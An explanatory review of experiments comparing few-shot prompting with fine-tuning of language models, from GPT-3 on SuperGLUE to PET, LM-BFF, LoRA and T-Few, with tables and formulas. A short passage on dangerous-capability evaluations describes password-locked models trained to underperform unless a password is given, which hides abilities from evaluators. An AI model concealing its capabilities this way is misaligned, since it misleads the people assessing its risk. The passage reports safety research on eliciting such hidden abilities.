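# When few-shot prompting beats fine-tuning a language model, and how much data reverses the result

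## Two ways to use a handful of examples

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that its developers set by training it on a very large body of text. Someone with a few worked examples of a task can use them in two ways to get the model to do it. They can put the examples in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers, which leaves the weights unchanged. Or they can train the model further on the examples, which changes the weights. Prompting often scores better with very few examples, but training usually overtakes it when there are enough. Experimental estimates of how many are enough range from one to several thousand.

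### Four scrambled words

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 and tested it on many tasks, including a word puzzle. They rotated the letters of a common word, moving one or more from one end to the other, and asked the model for the original. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, print a prompt for this puzzle, which has a line of instruction followed by "asinoc = casino, yfrogg = froggy, plesim = simple, iggestb = biggest, astedro =". The correct continuation is "roasted".

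Each solved pair is a demonstration, meaning one task input together with a good answer. The demonstrations act through the network's attention layers, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the four solved pairs affect how the model processes the fifth item. Using examples in the prompt this way, without changing the model's weights, is called in-context learning. Few-shot prompting means supplying up to about a hundred demonstrations, roughly what fit into GPT-3's 2,048-token context window. Newer models have room for hundreds or thousands, and using that many is called many-shot prompting. On the rotated words, GPT-3 scored 3.66% with the instruction alone, 21.7% with one demonstration and 37.9% with a hundred.

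### The same words as training data

Fine-tuning is further training of a model's weights on task data, and it is supervised when the data are example answers. The four demonstrations become four training pairs:

| Input | Answer |
|---|---|
| asinoc = | casino |
| yfrogg = | froggy |
| plesim = | simple |
| iggestb = | biggest |

Training needs a number for how wrong the model is. The usual one is the next-token loss. For an input x and an answer of T tokens y₁ … y_T, it is

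L = −(1/T) Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}),

the average of the negative log-probability that the model gives to each correct token, given the input and the part of the answer before it. Suppose "casino" is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 0.04. The loss is then −ln 0.04, about 3.2. At a probability of one half it is 0.69, and at certainty it is zero.

The gradient of the loss, ∇L, lists for every weight how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. One training step moves all the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

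θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights and η for the learning rate, a small number chosen by the experimenter. One pass through all the training pairs is an epoch. A single epoch over four pairs allows at most four steps, which usually changes little, so experimenters with small datasets train for many epochs. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 steps with eight examples in each, on datasets of 20 to 70 examples, so the model saw every example about 110 to 400 times. After training, the model gets "astedro =" with no demonstrations.

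Full fine-tuning updates every weight, and for GPT-3 that means storing a fresh 350-gigabyte model for each task. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small set of added or selected parameters. Its commonest kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed. A network's layers consist largely of weight matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix W₀, with d rows and k columns, as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

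W = W₀ + BA

LoRA adds the product of two small matrices, BA, to a frozen weight matrix. B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is very small. An attention matrix in GPT-3 is 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million numbers, while A and B together hold 98,304 when r = 4. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. Applying LoRA at this rank to two of the attention matrices in each layer shrank the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

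### The crossover point

Let F(N) be the score after fine-tuning on N demonstrations, and P(N) the best score from a prompt that uses up to N of the same ones. The prompt can leave out demonstrations that do not fit or that lower the score. The crossover point is the smallest N at which F(N) ≥ P(N). Both scores are averages over repeated runs, which can differ a good deal, so a small lead may be due to chance. The reliable crossover point is the smallest N at which fine-tuning still scores higher after allowing for that variation.

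The number of examples at which fine-tuning overtakes prompting is meaningful only if both methods start from the same model and the same examples. Hu and colleagues come close to such a comparison. They tested GPT-3 on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing scores 33%. A prompt with six demonstrations reached 40.6%. After 40 epochs on 100 examples, the same model reached 60.2% with full fine-tuning and 63.8% with LoRA, and both methods reached about 90% on the whole set of 392,000 examples. Fine-tuning on 100 examples therefore did much better than a prompt with six, but these results don't locate the crossover point, because the prompt never had the 100 examples, which would probably have overflowed GPT-3's context window.

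The effort spent choosing settings is harder to equalise. Fine-tuning requires choosing a learning rate and a number of epochs, while prompting requires choosing the wording, the demonstrations and their order. An experimenter who trains on 16 examples but picks the learning rate by checking scores on 1,000 others has used 1,016 examples. A held-out set consists of examples kept out of both the prompt and training, either to choose settings or to measure the final score. Those used to choose settings belong in the count. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing one recipe in advance for every new task.

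P(N) is the best prompting score anyone has found, and a better one may be possible. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the best text prompt of practical length for a given model and task is NP-hard, so most computer scientists would expect that no efficient general method exists. The proof uses networks specially built to encode logic puzzles, so it concerns the worst case, and a good prompt may be easy to find on ordinary tasks. Still, experimenters have no general way to confirm that a prompt is the best one, and if they don't search thoroughly, fine-tuning will appear to win with fewer examples than it actually needs.

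### Why training should win eventually

The case for fine-tuning rests on the claim that weights can encode whatever a prompt achieves. This is true almost by definition for prompt tuning, a version of fine-tuning that trains a block of vectors placed in front of the input and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. The model converts a text prompt into vectors of the same kind, so every text prompt is one possible setting of the block. The best setting therefore cannot do worse than the best text prompt of the same length.

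For a model's ordinary weights the argument takes more work. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, considered an attention layer followed by a layer with weight matrix W. Say that the attention layer's output for some token is a without the prompt and a + δ with it. Now delete the prompt and add to W the matrix

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Then (W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wδ = W(a + δ), which is what the next layer would have computed with the prompt. The added matrix has rank one, like a LoRA update with r = 1. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) reports that a model with these updates and no prompt matched the prompted model almost exactly in 32-bit arithmetic.

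But a and δ differ from token to token, so the proof gives a new patch for every token rather than one fixed set of weights. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) tried to fit a single permanent patch to Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. With ten examples, the prompted and patched models both scored 100% on adding and on multiplying numbers. On naming a country's capital, the prompted model scored 79.0% and the patched model 47.6%. Better weights for this task may well exist, since this was only one way to look for them.

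The limits on replacing fine-tuning with a prompt are firmer. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) shows that, under its assumptions, training the weights can make a model memorise any dataset, but tuning a prompt of any length cannot do this for every dataset. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained small networks to predict coin flips, where each sequence came from a coin with a random bias. Such a network uses the flips in its prompt to estimate the coin's bias, so a suitable prompt can prepare it for a coin with a bias of 0.2. They then tested a coin equally likely to have a bias of 0.2 or 0.8. Changing the weights can prepare the network for this coin, but no sequence of flips can, because flips narrow its estimate around a single value.

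The argument so far is about which weights exist, but F(N) depends on which weights training reaches from N examples. Ten pairs barely constrain billions of weights. A model could bring its loss on the four scrambled words close to zero by memorizing the four answers, and still fail on "astedro". The loss also doesn't measure how well the prompted model was doing.

A prompt's effect can be trained into the weights. In context distillation, as *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines it, the same model acts as a teacher that has the prompt and a student that does not, and training pulls the student's behaviour towards the teacher's. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) does this on answers that the student writes. However, context distillation starts from a prompt that already works and trains on the prompted model's outputs, whereas plain fine-tuning has only the ten demonstrations.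 The argument from what weights can encode is a reason to expect plain fine-tuning to overtake prompting at some amount of data, but we can't use it to predict that amount. Training on small samples can go wrong in so many ways that the answer has to come from experiments.

### A score is a lower bound

The choice between prompting and fine-tuning also matters for dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do things that could cause severe harm, such as aiding a cyberattack. Suppose a model solves 30% of the test tasks with the best available prompt. It can do at least that much, and perhaps much more. If fine-tuning on the same examples would have raised the score to 60%, an evaluator who only prompted has understated the risk by half. Elicitation means getting a model to show the full ability it already has, so an evaluator who tries both methods should rely on the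 higher score, provided that nobody used the test tasks to train the model or choose the prompt.

Researchers have deliberately built models that can do more than they show in an ordinary test. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes training a model on a strong model's answers when the prompt contains a password, and on a weak model's answers when the password is missing or wrong. Tested without the password, the model gets a low score that understates its ability.

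Fine-tuning may teach a model something it could not do before, in which case a score of 60% after training shows what the model can do once it has been given the training examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that before training, a model with a hidden ability can behave just like a model without it. They use toy models to show how the two might differ in the amount of data they need. Suppose a model can already rotate, reverse and alphabetise letters, and only needs to learn which operation is wanted. The pair "asinoc = casino" shows that it is rotation, because reversal would have given "conisa" and alphabetical order "acinos". In general, if a learner starts with m equally likely rules and an example fits just one of them, that example removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty, or ten bits for 1,024 rules.

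Teaching can take far more examples. If a task consists of n separate facts and each example shows one at random, covering them all takes about n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) examples, which is about 225 for 50 facts.

Donoway and colleagues also propose a measure that might tell the cases apart. For each training example, in order, they take the model's loss just before it trains on that example and subtract the finished model's average loss on fresh examples. The sum of these differences, which they call excess description length, estimates how much reusable information training has moved from the data into the weights. They take a stretch of rising gain per example as a sign of teaching. Early gains are harder to interpret, since the first few examples may only convey the answer format. The cases are idealised, and Donoway and colleagues offer them as illustrations of how learning might go in a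 real network.

The kind of training does not by itself show whether a model gained a new ability or already had it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good enough demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would never have produced alone, while reinforcement learning, which trains on scores for the model's own attempts, may only make existing behaviour more frequent. The difference matters to evaluators because it affects who could repeat the result. Almost anyone who can fine-tune the model could draw out an ability that needs only a few examples, but an ability that needs thousands of expert answers is available only to people who can get those answers.

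## GPT-3 in 2020 and the small fine-tuned models that answered it

Until 2020, getting a language model to do a new task usually meant fine-tuning it on thousands of examples. GPT-3 made few-shot prompting a serious alternative, and within months researchers responded with fine-tuned models hundreds of times smaller. These models were all far weaker than current ones, so their scores don't show where the crossover point lies today. The experiments are still useful because most of them didn't compare the two methods on equal terms, and the difference in conditions often decided which method won.

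### GPT-3 on SuperGLUE

The best-known comparison used SuperGLUE (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of eight tasks that test understanding of English. The overall score is the unweighted average across the tasks, and people score about 89.8.

Brown and colleagues put 32 examples of each task in the prompt of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and did not update the parameters. GPT-3 averaged 71.8 on the SuperGLUE benchmark. BERT-Large, an older Google model, had scored 69.0 after fine-tuning, and the best fine-tuned system had scored 89.0.

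| Task | Training examples | BERT-Large, fine-tuned | GPT-3, 32 demonstrations | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | 9,427 | 77.4 | 76.4 | 91.0 |
| CB: does a statement follow from a text? | 250 | 83.6 | 75.6 | 96.9 |
| COPA: pick the likelier cause or effect | 400 | 70.6 | 92.0 | 94.8 |
| MultiRC: mark every correct answer | 5,100 | 24.1 | 30.5 | 62.3 |
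| ReCoRD: fill in a name missing from a news item | 101,000 | 71.3 | 90.2 | 92.5 |
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 2,500 | 71.7 | 69.0 | 92.5 |
| WiC: does a word mean the same in two sentences? | 6,000 | 69.6 | 49.4 | 76.1 |
| WSC: what does a pronoun refer to? | 554 | 64.6 | 80.1 | 93.8 |

(For CB, MultiRC and ReCoRD the overall average also counts a second measure, which the table leaves out.)

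GPT-3's 2.8-point lead is an average of large wins and large losses. It was 15 to 21 points ahead on COPA, ReCoRD and WSC, and 20 behind on WiC, where its 49.4% was no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues tried several other wordings for WiC, and none worked well. They suspected that GPT-3 was bad at comparing two pieces of text, which might also explain its weak results on RTE and CB.

They also varied the number of demonstrations and found that GPT-3 needed fewer than eight per task to pass BERT-Large's overall score. That comparison favors GPT-3 a little, because its scores came from the development sets (examples published for checking a system while it is being built) and BERT-Large's came from the hidden test sets. *It's Not Just Size That Matters* by Schick and Schütze (2020) gives GPT-3 an average of 73.2 on the development sets with 32 demonstrations, 1.4 points higher than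 on the test sets. GPT-3 could need somewhat more demonstrations to pass BERT-Large if both were scored on the same sets.

On six of the eight tasks, the experimenters gave GPT-3 a new random set of 32 examples from the training data for every test question. Its score is therefore an average over many sets, which makes it a good estimate of what a typical set would give. But someone with only 32 labelled examples could not have run the same test.

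### What the comparison left out

BERT-Large has roughly 300 million parameters, and GPT-3 has over 500 times as many. But BERT-Large trained on about 125,000 examples, while GPT-3 received 32 for each task.

The 125,000 figure overstates how much data BERT-Large had for each task, because Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy for each one, and about four fifths of the examples belong to ReCoRD. The CB copy beat GPT-3 with 250 examples, while the ReCoRD copy lost by 19 points with 101,000. With 554 examples on WSC, BERT-Large did slightly worse than always giving the more common answer. The amount of training data therefore doesn't explain which method won on which task. Model size probably explains more. The leading fine-tuned system of the time, Google's T5, had 11 billion parameters, and the best fine-tuned scores were above GPT-3's on all eight tasks.

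Brown and colleagues left fine-tuning GPT-3 for later because they wanted to study what a model could do without training for each task. Hu and colleagues reported some of the missing results a year later. On the RTE development set, GPT-3 scored 85.4 after fine-tuning, against 72.9 with 32 demonstrations in the prompt. RTE has only 2,500 training examples, so fine-tuning needed at most 2,500 to beat that prompt. This bound is loose, but both scores come from the same model.

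Their results on MNLI, the larger sentence-comparison task, also depended heavily on the kind of fine-tuning. With 100 training examples, full fine-tuning and LoRA were already well ahead of the six-demonstration prompt, but prompt tuning reached only 37.6%, below that prompt's 40.6%. Prompt tuning used a block of just 24 vectors, far fewer than six demonstrations take up, and 100 examples may have been too few to train it well. With 1,000 examples, prompt tuning reached 75.2%, so it overtook the six-demonstration prompt somewhere between 100 and 1,000 examples.

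### PET: 32 examples and a model 785 times smaller

Schick and Schütze tested whether ALBERT, a small model with 223 million parameters, could match GPT-3 if it also had only 32 labelled examples per task. They could not reuse GPT-3's examples because these mostly changed from question to question, so they drew 32 of their own at random. GPT-3's developers had told them that the choice of examples made little difference to GPT-3's scores.

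ALBERT is a masked language model: its pre-training consisted of filling gaps in text, whereas GPT-3's consisted of continuing it. Their method, pattern-exploiting training or PET, makes use of this by turning every task into a fill-in-the-blank exercise. For BoolQ, the input might be the passage, then the question, then "Answer:" and a gap. The model's answer is whichever of "yes" and "no" it finds more probable in the gap. Training proceeds as follows:

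1. Write several such patterns for the task, and for each one fine-tune three copies of the model on the 32 examples.
2. Let all the copies together label a set of up to 20,000 unlabelled texts, recording how probable they find each answer.
3. Train one ordinary classifier on those labels.

A variant called iPET repeats the labelling over several generations, with the models producing larger and larger training sets for one another.

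On the SuperGLUE test sets, PET averaged 74.0 and iPET 75.4, against GPT-3's 71.8. Schick and Schütze took all their settings from an earlier paper instead of choosing them with a held-out set. They could not tell whether OpenAI had tuned the wording of GPT-3's prompts, which would have given GPT-3 an advantage. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) found that prompts chosen with held-out examples scored 5 to 7 points higher than prompts chosen without them.

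PET had unlabelled text that GPT-3 lacked, but didn't need it for accuracy. On CB, RTE and MultiRC, the fine-tuned models voting together averaged 68.0 without any unlabelled text, while the final classifier, which used it, averaged 66.6. The unlabelled text serves mainly to combine many models into one.

The fill-in-the-blank format mattered far more. ALBERT averaged 43.0 on those three tasks when Schick and Schütze fine-tuned it in the usual way on the same 32 examples, without patterns, and 38.5 when they used the patterns without training. Training it with the patterns raised the average to the high sixties.

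I would not read much into the margin over GPT-3, though.

The size of the lead depends on which 32 examples are drawn. With three different random sets, the voting copies' averages across the three tasks were 68.0, 63.2 and 67.6, compared with GPT-3's 65.4. It is fairest to say that a small fine-tuned model matched GPT-3. It also failed on WiC in the same way as GPT-3, scoring 50.7%, so 32 examples were too few for either method on that task.

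Schick and Schütze also ran a small comparison of fine-tuning and prompting, using the same model and the same 32 examples for both. They switched from ALBERT to XLNet because ALBERT can read only 512 tokens, too few for 32 demonstrations. Fine-tuning with PET scored 88.7% on CB and 60.4% on RTE, while prompting scored 56.3% and 49.5%. Fine-tuning won easily, but mostly because prompting worked so poorly with XLNet that its prompted score on RTE was no better than guessing.

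### LM-BFF: one small model, three methods

Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) ran a broader test on a single model in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*. They used RoBERTa-large, a masked language model with 355 million parameters, on 15 tasks. Each task had 16 training examples per class (possible answer), plus a development set of the same size for choosing the learning rate and other settings. A two-class task therefore used 64 labelled examples in total, and a six-class task used 192. They repeated everything on five random samples and used no unlabelled text.

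They compared three methods:

- In-context learning, with 32 random demonstrations in the prompt.
- Standard fine-tuning, which puts a new classifier layer on top of the model. For a two-class task this layer has 2,048 parameters that start at random values, and a few dozen examples have to set them.
- Prompt-based fine-tuning, which trains the model to fill a gap with a suitable word, as PET does. For film reviews the input is the review followed by "It was" and a gap, and the answers are "great" and "terrible". This adds no new parameters.

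On MNLI, with the same model and the same 48 training examples, in-context learning scored 52.0%, standard fine-tuning 45.8% and prompt-based fine-tuning 68.3%, so whether fine-tuning beat the prompt depended on the format of the answer. On film reviews (the SST-2 dataset), the three methods scored 84.8%, 81.4% and 92.7%, in the same order. On TREC, which sorts questions into six types, in-context learning scored only 26.2%, while standard and prompt-based fine-tuning reached 88.8% and 84.8%. Across the 15 tasks, standard fine-tuning beat in-context learning on ten and prompt-based fine-tuning beat it on all 15.

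The format helps because the model has already learned something about the answer words. When Gao and colleagues swapped the two words, so that "terrible" stood for a good review, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 83.2%, close to that of standard fine-tuning.

The full method, LM-BFF, adds a search for good prompt wordings to prompt-based fine-tuning and includes demonstrations in the input during both training and testing. It gained 11 points on average over standard fine-tuning, which shows that prompting and training can work together. Its advantage shrinks as data grows. On SNLI, a three-class task much like MNLI, standard fine-tuning caught up at about 256 examples per class, or 768 in total.

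The weakness in this evidence is that RoBERTa-large gained almost nothing from demonstrations. On SST-2 it scored 83.6% with none and 84.8% with 32. Gao and colleagues thought that small models were probably not capable enough to use a prompt in GPT-3's way. Fine-tuning with 16 examples per class beat in-context learning in a model that was barely capable of in-context learning, so we can't infer that fine-tuning would also have won in GPT-3.

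### How many examples the wording is worth

PET and LM-BFF both suggest that putting a task into words saves training examples. *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021) measured how many by comparing two ways of fine-tuning RoBERTa-large. One trains the model with a new classifier layer, and the other trains it to fill a gap with an answer word. "Prompt" here means only the wording around the gap, and neither method includes demonstrations in the input.

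They trained both versions on 10 examples, then 15, 20, 32 and so on up to the full dataset, with four runs at each size. This gives two curves of accuracy against number of examples. Let n_C(a) be the number of examples that the classifier version needs to reach accuracy a, and n_W(a) the number that the worded version needs. The advantage of the wording is the average difference over the range of accuracies, from a₁ to a₂, that both versions reach:

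advantage = 1/(a₂ − a₁) × ∫ (n_C(a) − n_W(a)) da

The integral is the area between the two curves, and dividing it by the height of the range gives the average difference in the number of examples needed. Suppose the worded version reaches 60%, 70% and 80% with 50, 100 and 300 examples, and the classifier version needs 250, 500 and 1,100. The differences are 200, 400 and 800. If straight lines connect the points, the area is 3,000 for the lower ten percentage points and 6,000 for the upper ten. Dividing the total of 9,000 by 20 gives the worded version an average advantage of 450 examples.

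Le Scao and Rush also ran a control that replaced the answer words with random first names, so that a name might stand for "yes". The rest of the prompt stayed the same, but the model had to learn from training what each name stood for.

| Task | Advantage of wording over a classifier (examples) | Advantage of real answer words over random names (examples) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 3,506 ± 536 | 150 ± 252 |
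| BoolQ | 752 ± 46 | 299 ± 81 |
| RTE | 282 ± 34 | 404 ± 68 |
| CB | 90 ± 2 | 78 ± 2 |
| WiC | −424 ± 74 | −354 ± 166 |

Prompting's advantage was also a few hundred examples on COPA, MultiRC and WSC, though with much wider margins of error. On WiC, where GPT-3 and PET had failed, the prompt wording hurt performance, and the classifier version needed about 424 fewer examples than the prompted one.

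When the control used meaningless answer words, most of the benefit disappeared on CB, a small dataset. Nearly all of it remained on MNLI, a large one, apparently because thousands of examples are enough to teach the model what the words stand for.

The MNLI figure is an average over accuracy levels, and near the top, where both curves are almost flat, a tiny difference in accuracy corresponds to thousands of examples. It therefore doesn't mean that someone with 50 examples gets the equivalent of 3,550. It also doesn't show that few-shot prompting beats training until there are 3,500 examples, since the comparison included no untrained model. The figure affects the crossover point indirectly. Choosing between a classifier and a worded answer can shift the fine-tuning curve by hundreds or thousands of examples, which also shifts any crossover point measured against that curve.

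### Better prompts from the same labels

By 2022, prompting methods were improving too. *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners* (Su, Kasai and colleagues, 2022) covers the case where someone has plenty of unlabelled inputs but can label only 18 or 100 of them. The method first chooses which inputs to label, using a procedure called vote-k, and then chooses which of the labelled examples to show the model for each test question.

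Vote-k starts from up to 3,000 unlabelled inputs and links each one to the 150 most similar. It chooses the first tenth of the examples by picking inputs that many others are linked to, giving less weight to regions where it has already picked something. The language model then answers all the remaining inputs, using those examples as demonstrations. Vote-k picks the rest from across the range of the model's confidence, skipping the inputs where confidence was highest. At test time, a search finds the labelled examples most similar to the question and fills the prompt with them, about 13 on average.

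Su and colleagues compared prompting GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, with fine-tuning RoBERTa-large. The tasks included choosing the most sensible continuation of a scene (HellaSwag) and identifying whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC).

| Method | Labelled examples | HellaSwag | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, random examples | 100 | 55.6 | 56.3 |
| Fine-tuning, vote-k after removing outliers | 100 | 59.6 | 60.4 |
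| Prompting, random examples | 18 | 62.5 | 59.6 |
| Prompting, vote-k | 18 | 67.4 | 64.2 |
| Prompting, random examples | 100 | 65.2 | 63.5 |
| Prompting, vote-k | 100 | 70.7 | 70.7 |

Prompting beat fine-tuning when both used the same number of labeled examples. On HellaSwag, prompting with 18 labeled examples beat fine-tuning on 100, and fine-tuning needed about 1,000 to match the prompted model. On a third task, tracking what a customer has asked for in a booking conversation, fine-tuning needed about 800. The prompted model for that task was OpenAI's Codex, a relative of GPT-3, which scored 42.8% with 18 chosen examples and 51.4% with 100.

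Retrieval accounts for much of this. When the prompt examples were picked at random from the 100 chosen by vote-k, instead of retrieved for each question, scores fell from 70.7% to 62.5% on HellaSwag and from 51.4% to 35.6% on the booking task. Labelling more examples can therefore improve a prompt even after the context window is full, because some of them are more likely to resemble the question. An experimenter who tests only one fixed prompt will underestimate P(N), the best prompting score.

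A baseline that Gao and colleagues report implies that about 68% of the MRPC test pairs have the same meaning. A program that always answered "same meaning" would therefore beat every entry in the MRPC column except the last. Neither fine-tuning on 100 examples nor most of the prompts really got a model to do the task.

The two sides also used different models, as in 2020. GPT-J is about 17 times the size of RoBERTa-large, and Codex is probably far larger. Su and colleagues chose this setup because fine-tuning the large models was too expensive for many users. Their comparison is the relevant one for someone choosing between prompting a big model and training a small one, but it doesn't show whether GPT-J would have done even better if fine-tuned on those 100 examples. Testing that requires prompting and fine-tuning the same model.

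## Equal examples and matched models in 2022 and 2023

Two studies came closer to a fair comparison of prompting and fine-tuning. In 2022 Liu and colleagues fine-tuned T0 on as many examples per task as GPT-3 had received in its prompts. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) matched the number of examples and also used the same model, OPT, for both methods. Both studies challenged the view that prompting works better when examples are scarce, though T0 and OPT are now long out of date.

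### T-Few

Liu and colleagues' recipe, T-Few, starts from T0, an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 with extra training on 35 datasets, each rewritten as instructions with answers. They tested it on 11 other datasets. Five are from SuperGLUE (RTE, CB, COPA, WSC and WiC). The rest are HellaSwag, Story Cloze (choosing the right ending for a story), Winogrande (a larger pronoun test than WSC) and the three rounds of ANLI, whose sentence pairs people wrote to fool language models.

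GPT-3 had received 20 to 70 demonstrations, depending on the dataset. OpenAI had not published which ones, so Liu and colleagues drew five random sets of the same size for each dataset and reported the median score.

They also invented a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, called (IA)³. In an attention layer, every token produces a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key sets how much of the other's value it takes in. (IA)³ multiplies each component of the keys and values by a learned factor, and does the same to the activations inside the feed-forward layer that follows:

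attention: softmax(Q(l_k ⊙ Kᵀ) / √d_k)(l_v ⊙ V)

feed-forward: (l_ff ⊙ γ(W₁x))W₂

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d_k is the number of entries in each key, γ is a fixed nonlinear function, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Training changes only the vectors l_k, l_v and l_ff. Their entries all start at one, which leaves the model unchanged. Training can then suppress a component by moving its entry towards zero or amplify it by raising the entry above one.

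On a 3-billion-parameter T0, (IA)³ trained 540,000 parameters, compared with 9.1 million for LoRA. (IA)³ averaged 64.6% on the 11 datasets, full fine-tuning 63.3% and LoRA 62.8%. None of the other parameter-efficient methods that Liu and colleagues tried beat full fine-tuning.

The recipe adds two losses to the usual next-token loss, because the test is to rank a fixed list of answers. The unlikelihood loss penalises probability given to wrong answers. It is the average of −log(1 − p) over their tokens, where p is the token's probability, so a wrong token contributes 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.04 when p is 0.04.

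The other loss deals with length. Suppose the right answer has four tokens, each with probability 0.6, and a wrong answer has one token with probability 0.2. The right answer's total probability is 0.6⁴, about 0.13, so a ranking by total probability picks the wrong one. Ranking by β, the average log-probability per token, picks the right one, at −0.51 against −1.61. The length-normalised loss trains the model for this second ranking:

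L_LN = −log[e^β(right) / (e^β(right) + Σ e^β(wrong))]

Here the loss is −log(0.6/0.8), or 0.29. With full fine-tuning of the small T0, this loss raised the average from 60.7% to 62.7%, and adding the unlikelihood loss raised it to 63.3%.

Finally, Liu and colleagues trained the (IA)³ vectors on T0's own mixture of tasks before fine-tuning them on each test dataset. The full recipe on the 11-billion-parameter T0 gave these averages:

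| Model | Use of the examples | Accuracy | Operations per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Few, 11 billion | fine-tuning | 72.4% | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| T0, 11 billion | none | 66.9% | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| T5+LM, 11 billion | prompt | 49.6% | 4.5 × 10¹³ |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | prompt | 57.2% | 5.4 × 10¹³ |
| GPT-3, 13 billion | prompt | 60.3% | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | prompt | 66.6% | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |

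(T5+LM is the model from which T0 was made: T5 with some further training in continuing text.)

T-Few beat the largest GPT-3 model by 5.8 points and the GPT-3 model closest to it in size by 12 points. Much of the lead over the largest model comes from ANLI, where GPT-3 scored 34% to 40% and random guessing would score 33%. On the other eight datasets, T-Few averaged 80.3% and GPT-3 averaged 77.8%. GPT-3 was ahead on HellaSwag, by 79.3% to 67.1%, and on Winogrande, by 77.7% to 74.3%.

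The two extra losses and the preliminary training of the vectors account for less than half of the lead. Without them, the recipe still averaged 69.7%. Liu and colleagues chose these additions by comparing scores on the same 11 datasets, using the smaller T0, so the final result is probably a little inflated.

RAFT, a benchmark of 11 practical classification tasks, does not have that problem. Each task comes with 50 labelled examples, and the test answers are secret. T-Few scored 75.8%, compared with 73.5% for the human baseline, 69.6% for PET and 62.7% for GPT-3. T-Few beat GPT-3 on ten of the 11 tasks. The widest gap was on sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types, where T-Few scored 69.5% and GPT-3 scored 29.9%. Fifty examples cannot cover 77 types, so Liu and colleagues listed all the type names in the input for this task.

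### What each answer costs

The last column of the table counts single arithmetic operations. GPT-3 needs about two per parameter for each token it reads. T0 needs about one, because each token passes through only half of the network. A typical question with its answer options took 103 tokens, a demonstration took 98, and the median prompt had 41 demonstrations:

GPT-3: 2 × 175 billion × (41 × 98 + 103) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁵

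T-Few: 11 billion × 103 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹²

GPT-3 therefore needs nearly 1,300 times as much computation per answer as T-Few, but only a factor of 40 comes from processing the demonstrations. GPT-3's greater size accounts for a factor of 16, and the difference in architecture accounts for a factor of two. Someone who asks many questions with the same demonstrations can process them once and store the result, which removes most of the factor of 40.

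Training took about 2.7 × 10¹⁶ operations per dataset, as many as the prompted GPT-3 uses to answer 20 questions. It ran for half an hour on one graphics processor and cost about $2 in 2022.

### T0's head start

One objection is that T0 had already trained on many prompted tasks and GPT-3 had not. T0's training mixture excluded the types of task used in the test, which were sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. But it did train T0 to read an instruction and choose an answer in the expected form, which is much of what demonstrations in a prompt convey.

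T0's score with no examples supports the objection. Liu and colleagues report it as 66.9%, slightly above the prompted GPT-3's score. The 11 T0 scores they list average only 62.5%, so 66.9% may be too high, but even 62.5% is higher than the score of the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 with its full set of demonstrations.

Albalak, Raffel and Wang (2023), in *Improving Few-Shot Generalization by Exploring and Exploiting Auxiliary Data*, measured the head start more directly. They used 3-billion-parameter models and the same 11 datasets, again with 20 to 70 examples, but held out half of the examples to decide when to stop training. Plain fine-tuning averaged 52.8% when it started from T5+LM and 56.4% when it started from T0. They then trained T5+LM on the target examples and T0's 35 datasets together, using an algorithm that picked the most helpful datasets as training went on. This reached 62.1%,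 more than nine points above plain fine-tuning of the same model on the same target examples.

T-Few's win over GPT-3 depended partly on a large amount of labelled data for other tasks, so it is weaker evidence about a model that has only been pre-trained on text.

A comparison within the T5 family would avoid this problem, but T5+LM was given a poor prompt, and its score of only 49.6% makes fine-tuning look like the easy winner. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting the Potential of Seq2Seq Models as Robust Few-Shot Learners*, prompted the original 11-billion-parameter T5 on the same datasets. They put a marker familiar from T5's pre-training where the answer should go, and had the model read each demonstration separately alongside the question before combining the results. This averaged 59.0%, more than the 3-billion-parameter T5+LM reached after plain fine-tuning. The models differ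 in size, so the two scores don't show how much data fine-tuning needs to overtake prompting.

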